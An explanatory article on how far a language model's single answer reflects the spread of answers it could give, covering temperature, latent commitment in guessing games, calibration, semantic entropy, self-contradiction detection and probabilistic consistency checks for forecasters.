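# Whether a language model's single answer reflects the uncertainty and disagreement behind it

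## One answer and the distribution it is drawn from

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. When a person types a question, the model returns one answer, usually in fluent prose. It also assigns some probability to many other answers, a few of which may contradict the one it returned. If the person pressed "regenerate", one of those might appear instead.

Researchers study how much a reader can learn from a single answer about the spread of answers the model could have given. This spread differs from the chance of error, since a model can make the same mistake every time, or vary its answers and be right only one time in three. How sure an answer sounds may not reflect either the spread or the chance of error.

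A *single-pass answer* is one response, generated without drawing others for comparison. It may include a reasoning trace, the working that some models write out before they reply. The *answer distribution* is the set of probabilities a model assigns to all the answers it could give to one prompt.

### How a model turns probabilities into text

Language models work in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model itself as a conditional probability distribution. Given any sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. A separate decoding rule picks one token, which is added to the sequence, and the model runs again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

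Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after a setting called temperature has reshaped them. The network first produces a raw score z for each token, and the probability of token i at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

If three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature T = 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The top token's probability rises to 0.87 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at T = 2. It approaches 1 as T approaches zero, which is why people also call greedy decoding "temperature zero".

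Greedy decoding does not always produce the most probable string. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.6 and leads to two equally likely endings, while another has probability 0.4 and leads to only one. Greedy decoding chooses the first token and produces a string with probability 0.3, even though the string that begins with the second token has probability 0.4.

A model's most likely reply may not have the most likely meaning, because the model assigns probabilities to strings and several strings can mean the same thing. Suppose someone asks whether a bridge was finished by 1900, and the model can give one of four single-token replies. "No" has probability 0.4, while "Yes", "Yeah" and "Correct" have probability 0.2 each. Greedy decoding outputs "No" because it is the most likely token, even though the replies that mean yes have a combined probability of 0.6.

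Sampling at T = 1 would give a yes six times in ten. At T = 0.5, the formula squares each probability and rescales, so "No" gets 0.16/0.28, or about 0.57. Yes and no are equally likely at a temperature of about 0.63. Temperature, which most users treat as a control for randomness, can therefore change which meaning is in the majority.

A *meaning class* is a group of differently worded answers with the same meaning, and its probability is the sum of its members' probabilities. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates this for a finite list of possible answers by adding up the probabilities of the phrasings listed for each answer, then dividing by the total over all the answers. The result depends on the list. Omitting "Correct", for example, lowers the probability of the yes answer from 0.6 to 0.5 (0.4 out of 0.8). For open questions nobody can list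 every phrasing, so researchers sample answers and group them by meaning. They do this to calculate semantic entropy, a measure of how widely samples scatter over meanings.

### A birth year, asked twenty times

Suppose a user asks a model when a certain politician was born, and the model answers 1961. Someone else asks the same model the same question twenty times, at temperature 1, in a new conversation each time. Eleven answers give 1961, six give 1962 and three give 1955. These counts are invented, but the set-up is based on a real study. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) sampled 20 additional answers to each question and checked which of them contradicted the original.

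The *sample agreement* of a meaning class is the share of repeated answers that fall in it. Here it is 0.55 for 1961, 0.30 for 1962 and 0.15 for 1955. These are rough estimates. With eleven of only twenty draws giving 1961, the model's underlying probability of that answer could plausibly be between about a third and about three quarters.

"August 4, 1961" and "1961" differ in wording and detail, but they don't contradict each other. Yona and colleagues therefore count contradictions, defining confidence in an answer as one minus the share of samples that contradict it. By that rule, "1961" scores 0.55. The vaguer answer "in the early 1960s" would score 0.85, because only the three 1955 samples contradict it.

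The user sees only the answer, not the distribution it is drawn from. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the question of France's main city. In its example, the model gives most of its probability to Paris and some to Toulouse and Marseille, and the greedy reply mentions only Paris. Adding "75%" to that reply would help, but the user still would not learn which other cities the model considered possible.

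### Was there an answer before the model printed it?

A model that answers 1961 may not have settled on that year before answering. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment based on the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chat model to think of an object without naming it, asks yes/no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The model names something that fits all its earlier replies. When the person regenerates that last turn, the model sometimes names a different object that fits just as well. An honest player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one both times.

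The argument is strong because both endings follow the same transcript up to the last question, and for a standard model with fixed weights the transcript determines the model's internal state. Servers keep a cache of intermediate results for speed, but Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, point out that this cache is a deterministic function of the tokens and the weights, so it holds no trace of a "choice" that the model never wrote down. Sampling the last reply must therefore have produced the difference between the two objects.

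If the model named the same object on every regeneration, that would show a strong preference at the moment of asking, but not that it had chosen the object earlier. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, calls this mistaken inference "deferred commitment" and tested it on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model saw ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later which they had chosen, the models spread their answers over the ten options. When Shkolnikov instead wrote a secret choice into the context, the models put about 99.9% of their answer probability on it, which shows that they could keep to a secret choice once one existed.

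In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of an integer from 1 to 10, then asked in separate conversations whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If a model holds one number and answers honestly, its probabilities of answering "yes" to the ten questions must add up to 1. For eleven of the models the sum was below 0.05, because they answered "no" almost every time. When models did answer "yes", it was most often to 7.

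A sum near 1 on one range proves little, because the same model's sum can be far from 1 on another. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085 on the range 1 to 10, but 2.18 on the range 1 to 3 and 0.08 on the range 1 to 20. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well produce different sums.

Huang and colleagues also played a game in which they asked GPT-4o up to 250 yes/no questions about the size, weight and other properties of a hidden object. The model contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games, which they took as evidence that no stable object lay behind the answers. Their control weakens that interpretation, because the model still contradicted itself in 145 games when they told it the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings. Most of those failures look like comparison errors, which a model can make whether or not it has settled on an object.

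Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove the general case in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. When a model sees only the public conversation, two different secret words can both fit everything said so far. If the player then guesses a letter that only one of them contains, the correct reply depends on which word is the secret. But the model's input is the same in both cases, so it has the same distribution over replies and cannot be answering from a fixed secret.

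To test this, the researchers played four turns of Hangman, then copied the conversation into several branches. They asked for the word in one branch and about rival candidates in the others. Without their hidden reasoning from earlier turns, four open-weight models confirmed the word they had revealed, and only that word, in 2% to 12% of games. With that reasoning kept in the context, they did so in 82% to 98% of games. Shanahan and colleagues had already suggested in a footnote that a hidden monologue could record the object.

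Commercial products show the same thing, though the evidence is more limited. Baldelli and colleagues found that Gemini 3 picked the word GALAXY in its reasoning summary on the first turn. On the second turn, its reasoning gave the word as JUNGLE, and it said the word had no A. Kocakir and Ugurdag played five number-guessing games with ChatGPT's voice mode, in Turkish on a single day. ChatGPT contradicted itself in all five, by the seventh turn at the latest. In one game, its answers left only one possible number, 73685, and it rejected that number too.

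Kocakir and Ugurdag also simulated a host that holds no number and samples each reply from those consistent with the game so far. This host never contradicts itself, and nobody could tell it from an honest host by playing. Games with either host last 5.92 guesses on average.

This applies only partly to a birth year. A secret number has no right answer for the model to learn in training, but a model may learn a fact so firmly that nearly every draw gives the same answer. We can reasonably say that the model holds such an answer in advance. When the draws are split between years, the weights and the prompt fix the probabilities at 55% and 30%, but nothing before the draw distinguishes a run that prints 1961 from one that prints 1962.

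The sampled token that determines the answer can also come well before the answer appears, because each token in a reasoning trace influences those that follow. Zhang and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on simple arithmetic questions that required it to write several lines before giving its answer. By their measure, the model's preference settled on its eventual answer an average of 17 to 31 tokens before a reader could have identified it. In eight cases, that answer was wrong. They used greedy decoding and very easy tasks, so the gap may differ in long chains of reasoning.

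### Why temperature zero does not always repeat itself

On commercial services, the same prompt often produces different text on different runs even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw and so should always give the same result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the main cause to the way servers group requests.

Computers store decimals with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is and affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Other users' traffic therefore slightly changes the scores the model gives to tokens, and when two tokens are nearly tied,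 this can swap their ranking.

Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, instead reduce the rounding error by storing weights in 16 bits and computing in 32.

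This kind of variation is a poor substitute for sampling. It appears when two tokens are almost equally probable, and the first divergence in the Feynman runs barely changed the meaning. In the birth-year example, 1961 leads 1962 by 25 points, far too much for a rounding error to reverse. A user who asked twenty times at temperature zero would probably read "1961" every time and wrongly conclude that the model had no other candidates.

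### Measures of confidence and correctness

*Accuracy* is the share of answers that are correct, so 71 right out of 100 is 0.71. Measuring it requires a source of correct answers outside the model.

*Intrinsic confidence* is how strongly the model favours an answer. Researchers estimate it from repeated samples, token probabilities or the network's internal states. For "1961", the estimate from samples is 0.55. *Stated confidence* is the confidence the model reports when asked. If it replies "90%", its stated confidence is 0.90. The two figures can differ.

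Yona and colleagues define the *decisiveness* of an answer's wording as the probability that a reader would give to the claim, judging by the response alone. A flat "1961" might score close to 1, and "I think 1961, but I'm not sure" perhaps 0.5. *Faithfulness* is how closely decisiveness matches intrinsic confidence, whether or not the answer is right, and its score is based on the gap between the two. If the flat "1961" has a decisiveness of 1 and the model's confidence in it is 0.55, the gap is 0.45.

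*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy over many answers. Of the answers given with 70% confidence, 70% should be right. Calibration makes little sense for one answer, which is either right or wrong. The usual summary is *expected calibration error*. To compute it, one sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 0.9 confidence and gets 45 right (0.75), and gives 40 answers at 0.6 confidence and gets 26 right (0.65). The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

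Confidence scores can have a low calibration error and still be useless. The model in that example gets 71 of its 100 answers right. If it had given each answer a confidence of 0.71, its calibration error would be zero, but a user couldn't tell from the scores which answers to double-check.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) detects this problem. It is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, three of the four correct–wrong pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. The constant score of 0.71 has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure how closely they match the accuracy. Halving all four scores in the example would leave it at 0.75.

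Accuracy and faithfulness can vary independently. The table gives four versions of the birth-year case.

| Samples giving 1961 | What the user sees | True year | Correct? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 of 20 | "I think 1961, but I'm not sure" | 1961 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 of 20 | "1961" | 1962 | No | Yes |
| 11 of 20 | "1961" | 1961 | Yes | No |
| 11 of 20 | "1961" | 1962 | No | No |

In the last three rows, the user sees the same year. Sampling more answers would distinguish the unanimous case from the two split ones, but the user would still have to look up the year to learn whether it is right.

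## Disagreement between samples as a measure of uncertainty

A user can learn what other answers a model could have given by asking the same question again and comparing the results. One well-known method of this kind is meant to improve answers rather than measure uncertainty, but it shows why disagreement between answers is informative.

### Majority voting

*Majority voting* means sampling several answers to one prompt and returning the most common one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* for problems that a model solves by writing out its working. Only the final answers count in the vote. In one of their examples, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to work out the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted only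 the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, one by subtracting both 20 and 15 from 60 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20.

The method assumes that correct lines of reasoning agree more often than mistaken ones, because different mistakes tend to lead to different answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting over 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%.

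Voting across samples can find the right answer even when the model usually gets the question wrong. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.3 and ten wrong answers have 0.07 each. Among 40 samples, the right answer should appear about 12 times and each wrong one about three times, so the vote almost always succeeds. If a single wrong answer has probability 0.4 instead, drawing more samples makes that answer more likely to win the vote.

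Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the whole solution, adjusted for length. Accuracy was 74.1%, no better than simple counting, because the model gave nearly the same adjusted probability to its right and wrong solutions. Agreement between samples was more informative, since accuracy on the maths problems rose with the share of samples that gave the most common answer. They suggested using low agreement as a sign of low confidence.

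### Semantic entropy

Counting votes is easy when answers are numbers or option letters, but when they are sentences, a program must first group them by meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) did this in *Semantic Uncertainty* to calculate semantic entropy.

The procedure first samples several answers to one question, typically ten. A second model then tests pairs of answers for entailment. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers belong to the same meaning class if each entails the other. The test includes the question because "Paris" is equivalent to a full sentence only when read as a reply to a question such as "What is the capital of France?" To save work, the program compares each new answer with only one member of each existing class.

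The last step is to compute the entropy of the classes:

H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of answers in each class. Suppose ten answers split 6, 3 and 1. The three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which add up to about 0.90 nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms. If all ten answers mean the same thing, p is 1, its logarithm is 0, and so is the entropy. If all ten differ, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30, the most that ten samples can give.

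Grouping answers by meaning keeps differences in wording from being counted as uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over the three strings but 0.33 over the two meanings.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of the method, published in *Nature* as *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They aimed to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random draw might have changed them. They tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, web searches and maths. They withheld the background passages supplied with some questions, so the models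 had to answer from memory.

For each question, the researchers drew ten answers at temperature 1 to calculate the entropy, and one at temperature 0.1 to mark as right or wrong. Across the 30 pairs of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for separating right answers from wrong ones. Entropy over wordings averaged 0.691, and showing the model its sampled answers and asking whether its main answer was true averaged 0.698. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

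Semantic entropy is only as reliable as the method used to group the answers. Asked when the British satellite service BSkyB digital launched, LLaMA 2 answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put the answers in different groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. The rule that Yona and colleagues used, which counts only contradictions, would have treated these answers as compatible.

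### Checking a long text

A biography contains dozens of claims, and two biographies of the same person never match completely. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, therefore score each sentence separately. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style biographies, then sampled 20 more versions of each. They used a model to check whether each new version supported each sentence in the original. A sentence's score is the fraction of new versions that did not support it, so a sentence that 15 of the 20 did not support scored 0.75. A score of 1 means the sentence is probably false.

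Human reviewers found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences, so the harder task was to pick out the accurate ones. Manakul and colleagues measured success at this by the area under the precision–recall curve, on which random scores would get 27 out of 100. GPT-3's average token probabilities got 54. The score was 67 when the judging model compared each sentence with resampled texts, and 73 when it used the opening of the person's Wikipedia article instead. Resampling gave most of the benefit of looking the person up, at least for an old model that made errors in most of its sentences.

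The method can penalise a true but unusual detail, because a version that leaves it out does not support it. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by using a program to split a biography into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three times, and the program computes semantic entropy over those answers and the original claim. Mentioning someone's education in one biography and their family in another therefore no longer seems like disagreement. On 150 claims that GPT-4 made about 21 people, semantic entropy predicted errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

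### What disagreement can mean

Variation in a model's answers can indicate uncertainty about the correct answer, depending on where the variation comes from.

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from variability in the data. For example, even someone who knows all about a fair coin cannot predict the next toss. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from missing information, so learning more reduces it. One standard way to separate them is to train many versions of a model and compare their answers. Suppose that, averaged over all the versions, A and B each have probability 0.5. If every version gives A half the time and B half the time, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half the versions always give A and the other half always give B, it is epistemic.

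In symbols, with Y for the answer and θ for the version of the model,

H(Y) = average of H(Y | θ) + I(Y; θ).

The last term, the mutual information, is how much one would learn about the answer by finding out which version produced it. The total entropy is 0.69 in both cases. It falls entirely in the first term when every version is uncertain, and entirely in the mutual information when each version is certain but they disagree.

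Semantic entropy uses samples from one version of the model, so it estimates only H(Y | θ), and *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) therefore classes it as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues use it to find gaps in a model's knowledge and explicitly do not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. These positions are compatible because a model trained to predict text can learn to spread its probability over several answers when the question gives it little information. Gaps in its knowledge may therefore appear as variation within one version, although other things produce the same variation.

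Samples can also disagree because the question is ambiguous. Suppose ten replies to "Who won the World Cup in 2019?" split into six for the United States, three for South Africa and one for England. The entropy is 0.90, as in the earlier example. But the United States won the women's football tournament, South Africa the rugby and England the men's cricket, and the model may know all three results. A user could check by naming the sport and sampling again. If the replies to each clarified question are unanimous, the disagreement came from the ambiguity.

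Clear questions can also have several right answers. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) built MACE, a benchmark of 12,000 such questions and single-answer ones in six domains. Each question has one, two, four or six correct answers. Many ask the model to name one person who won a certain award between two dates, and widening the range of dates adds correct answers without changing the kind of knowledge involved. They tested 15 ways of estimating confidence. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-70B, in percent.

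| Correct answers | Accuracy | Confidence from sample agreement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 94.7 |
| 4 | 59.9 | 40.2 | 93.1 |
| 6 | 61.7 | 35.9 | 92.3 |

As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, the questions became easier but the samples agreed less. Confidence estimated from agreement went from 3 points above accuracy to 26 points below it. The fall was larger in the 70B model (15 points) than in the 8B model of the same series (6 points). Wang, Ni and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's broader knowledge, which gives it more correct answers to alternate between.

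They propose adding up the probabilities of all the sampled answers instead of looking for a majority. If a model asked for a 1995 physics Nobel laureate gives probability 0.45 to each of the two winners, Martin Perl and Frederick Reines, its confidence would be 0.9. A model that is guessing spreads its probability over many names, so the few it produces have a low total probability. On a mixture of all four question types, this method did slightly better than sample agreement, with an AUROC of 0.767 compared with 0.753. But the sum doesn't detect uncertainty between a right answer and a wrong one, because a model that gave each 0.45 would also have a confidence of 0.9.

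Real gaps in knowledge also cause disagreement. When Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 what the protein STARD10 does, it described a different function each time, including inhibiting a growth pathway, organising the cell's skeleton and controlling genetic recombination. STARD10 actually transfers lipids. In another of their examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

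An even split between G12C and G12D has the same entropy, about 0.69, as an even split between Perl and Reines. But Perl and Reines both won the prize, so those answers do not contradict each other, whereas the two accounts of sotorasib do. Counting contradictions instead of differences could therefore help with questions like those in MACE, provided the judge has enough knowledge to recognise that both answers are acceptable.

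### How many samples are enough

Researchers have reported that small numbers of samples work well. Wang, Wei and colleagues found that 5 or 10 samples gave most of the benefit of voting. For the biographies, comparing each text with 4 others predicted its overall accuracy almost as well as comparing it with 20. The correlation with human marks was 0.76 with 4 and 0.78 with 20. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough for semantic entropy.

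The number of samples a user needs depends on the purpose. A vote requires only the most common answer, which shows up quickly. Finding rare answers takes many more samples. The chance that n samples all miss an answer of probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ, so ten samples have a 35% chance of missing an answer that the model gives 10% of the time. Even if ten samples agree, the model could still give other answers up to 26% of the time, at 95% confidence. That limit falls to 14% with twenty matching samples and 3% with a hundred.

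Because small samples miss rare meanings, they make semantic entropy look too low. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the shortfall in five open models, using the entropy from 100 samples as the reference. Their correction borrows from ecologists, who estimate how many species an area contains from the few they have seen. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably others that nobody has seen yet. For answers, a standard estimate of the total number of meanings is

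k × n / (n − f),

where n is the number of samples, k the number of meanings they contain, and f the number of meanings that appear exactly once. The split of 6, 3 and 1 gives 3 × 10 / 9, or 3.3 meanings, so little is missing. If one meaning appears five times and five others appear once each, the estimate is 6 × 10 / 5 = 12, twice the number seen.

McCabe and colleagues combine this estimate with one based on how similar the answers are, then adjust the entropy for the meanings that the sample probably missed. On biomedical questions, this adjustment cut the typical error of a ten-sample estimate from about 1.3 or 1.4 nats, depending on the model, to between 0.8 and 0.9. That error is still large, since ten samples can give an entropy of at most 2.30 nats. But a user deciding which answers to check only needs to rank them by uncertainty, and for this the estimated number of meanings alone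 did as well as or better than most of the methods the researchers compared.

A method can also need fewer samples if it gets more information from each one. In *Clustered Self-Assessment*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) group the sampled answers by meaning, then give the same model a multiple-choice question with these groups as the options, plus "None of the above". They use the probability the model assigns to each option as its confidence in that answer. With two extra samples, this method was competitive with others that used up to sixteen.

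In their experiments, the method had an AUROC of 0.940 for Qwen2.5-32B on trivia questions when it used eight extra samples. AUROC fell to 0.890 when they removed the sampling and asked the model about its answer alone, and to 0.874 when they kept the samples but did not group them. Ungrouped paraphrases divide the probability of one meaning among several options, much as "Yes", "Yeah" and "Correct" did in the bridge example. The method needs access to token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

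### Does agreement track correctness?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the main methods for measuring uncertainty in language models amount to unsupervised clustering, because they sort a model's answers into groups and measure how concentrated the answers are without comparing them with the facts. This description fits semantic entropy exactly. It fits less well when a method has the model judge whether its own answer is true, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge works by a different mechanism.

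Their central point, that consistent answers can be wrong, is right but not new. Farquhar and colleagues had already warned that semantic entropy cannot detect an error that a model repeats every time. Agreement was still evidence of correctness on their questions, with an AUROC near 0.8, but it does not guarantee that any one answer is correct.

Their data on disagreement between methods are harder to dismiss. For Qwen2.5-32B on a set of science questions, they compared the tenth of questions that each method rated most uncertain. The lists from semantic entropy and from the model's judgement of its own answer had an overlap of 0.080, measured as the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 100 with that overlap would share about 15 questions, compared with 10 by chance. Ties may explain part of the low overlap, since a handful of samples can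 produce only a few distinct entropy values. Even so, a hospital or law firm that sent the most uncertain tenth of answers to an expert would send very different ones depending on the method it chose.

Chen and colleagues also object that the scores depend on settings nobody can justify from first principles. Temperature is one such setting. If three single-token answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, their entropy is 0.90. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the entropy falls to 0.59, even though the model and the question are the same. A cut-off for "too uncertain" chosen at one temperature will therefore not carry over to another. Kuhn and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.5 best separated right answers from wrong ones, while the *Nature* study used 1 and found the method fairly insensitive to how the samples were drawn.

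Evidence from somewhat newer commercial models is mixed. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) drew five answers to each of 130 prompts from two GPT-4o models and two Claude 4.5 models, and computed the entropy of the final answers. AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The GPT-4o figure is very uncertain (95% interval 0.51 to 0.77) because the model made few errors. The paper concludes that its measure does as well as semantic entropy without needing to compare meanings. But it computed semantic entropy by matching the same extracted answers, so the two measures are almost identical and their similar performance is uninformative.

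*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) compared repeated sampling with scores from a single-pass answer, using ten open models and 1,810 multiple-choice questions from eleven medical specialties. The models wrote out full answers and ended with an option. To measure semantic entropy, the researchers drew ten answers per question, shuffling the options each time, and grouped the answers by the option chosen, so they didn't need to compare the answers' meanings. Semantic entropy gave the strongest overall results.

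For two models that reason at length before answering, they also tried to estimate uncertainty from a single reasoning trace. They counted its tokens, self-directed questions and uses of the word "Wait", then fitted a formula to predict from those counts whether the answer was correct. The table shows AUROC on the more common specialties.

| Score | Answers needed | DeepSeek-R1-70B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
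| Average token probability | 1 | 0.661 | 0.735 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 1 | 0.686 | 0.773 |
| Features of the reasoning trace | 1 | 0.793 | 0.769 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.837 | 0.861 |

The trace features recovered much of the advantage of sampling for DeepSeek-R1, but for s1.1 they did no better than the probability of the whole answer. Testoni and Calixto fitted the trace-feature formula on 40% of the dataset, using the correct answers, while semantic entropy had no such fitting. That may be why the formula had a lower calibration error than semantic entropy (0.014 against 0.051 for DeepSeek-R1), even though it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

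## Contradictions within a text and between answers to related questions

A model could give the same answer each time a user repeats a question but a conflicting answer when the user rewords it. Resampling the original prompt would not reveal this conflict. Resampling can also miss contradictions within one long text, or between a model's reasoning and its final answer.

### Two statements about one fact

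When two statements contradict each other, at least one must be false, and a reader can know this without looking anything up. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, used this to find errors in encyclopedia-style descriptions of 30 subjects written by four models.

The method checks a description sentence by sentence. In one example, ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955. A small program reduced this to three parts: the subject ("He"), the relation ("was born") and the date. ChatGPT then received the text before that sentence, plus the first two parts, and wrote a new sentence to fill in the third. This time it gave his birth year as 1960. Both years were wrong, as Freeman was born in 1957. A model then compared the two sentences, explained whether they conflicted and answered yes or no.

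Leaving one part blank forces the new sentence to cover the same fact without determining its content. A model asked to rephrase the original sentence would have little room to disagree with it, and one asked only to continue the text might write about something else.

The method produced a contradiction for 15.7% of sentences from GPT-4, 17.7% from ChatGPT, 19.0% from Llama 2 and 22.9% from Vicuna-13B, a smaller model. These are 2023 models, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

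A reader of Freeman's description would not have noticed a contradiction, because the sentence with 1960 was never in it. The method resamples one fact at a time, which is closer to the biography checks of Manakul and colleagues than to proofreading. Mündler and colleagues left the comparison of sentences at different places in a text to future work. One obstacle is the number of pairs, which rises from 66 in a description of 12 sentences to 44,850 in a report of 300.

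A finished text probably contains fewer contradictions than these rates suggest, because the model generates each sentence based on what it has already written. Once "1955" is in the description, a later sentence about Freeman's age at graduation will probably use that year. All the dates in a biography can therefore be consistent because they depend on one early guess, so consistency within a text is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between separately generated texts.

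Finding a contradiction does not show which statement to keep, and in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs, both sentences were false. Mündler and colleagues therefore had a model delete the conflicting information, which removed 89.5% of the contradictions from ChatGPT's descriptions. In one case, ChatGPT had called the PlayStation 4 the eighth generation of the PlayStation series, then correctly called it the fourth on a second attempt. The revised text gave only the console's release year, 2013. The revision removed the error, the correct answer, and any sign that the model had given two different answers.

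### Probabilities that do not add up

Contradictions between probabilities are harder to spot. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to the claim that a certain party will win an election and, in a new conversation, 0.5 to the claim that it will not. Exactly one of these claims will be true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2.

Each probability can be treated as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Anyone who buys both tickets pays $1.20 and collects $1 whatever happens, so they are sure to lose $0.20. If the tickets were $0.40 each, the buyer would be sure to gain $0.20 and the seller would lose it. A set of bets that guarantees a loss to someone who accepts them is called a Dutch book.

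In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues turned this idea into tests based on ten rules of probability. They took questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and wrote others from news articles. They used GPT-4o to generate logically related versions of these questions, and each forecasting model answered every version separately. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, broke four of the rules.

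| Rule | What it requires | Failures, forecasting sites | Failures, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B) if A and B mean the same | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% | 18% |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

The consequence rule has the lowest failure rates partly because it is easy to satisfy. If a model picked both probabilities at random, it would put them in the right order about half the time, but they would rarely add up to almost exactly 1.

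These figures count only violations above a certain size. Paleka and colleagues measure size by how much a trader could be sure of winning from an automated market maker, a program that starts with the model's forecasts as prices and adjusts them as people trade. A trader who moves a claim's price from q to p receives log(p/q) if the claim is true and log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it is false. Measuring only how far the total is from 1 would treat forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 the same as 0.89 and 0.01, since both pairs are off by 0.1.

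Let a be the model's probability for a claim and b its probability for the negation. A trader who moves these prices to p and 1 − p receives

2 log p − log[a(1 − b)] if the claim is true, and

2 log(1 − p) − log[(1 − a)b] if it is false.

The guaranteed profit is greatest when p makes these two amounts equal, and it is then

V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For forecasts of 0.7 and 0.5, the trader moves the prices to about 0.604 and 0.396 and is sure to win 0.043. This is less than the $0.20 in the ticket example because the market maker changes its prices as the trader buys or sells. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of 0.010, the threshold for a failure in the table. The profit for 0.89 and 0.01 is 0.057, more than five times as much, because the measure is stricter near 0 and 1.

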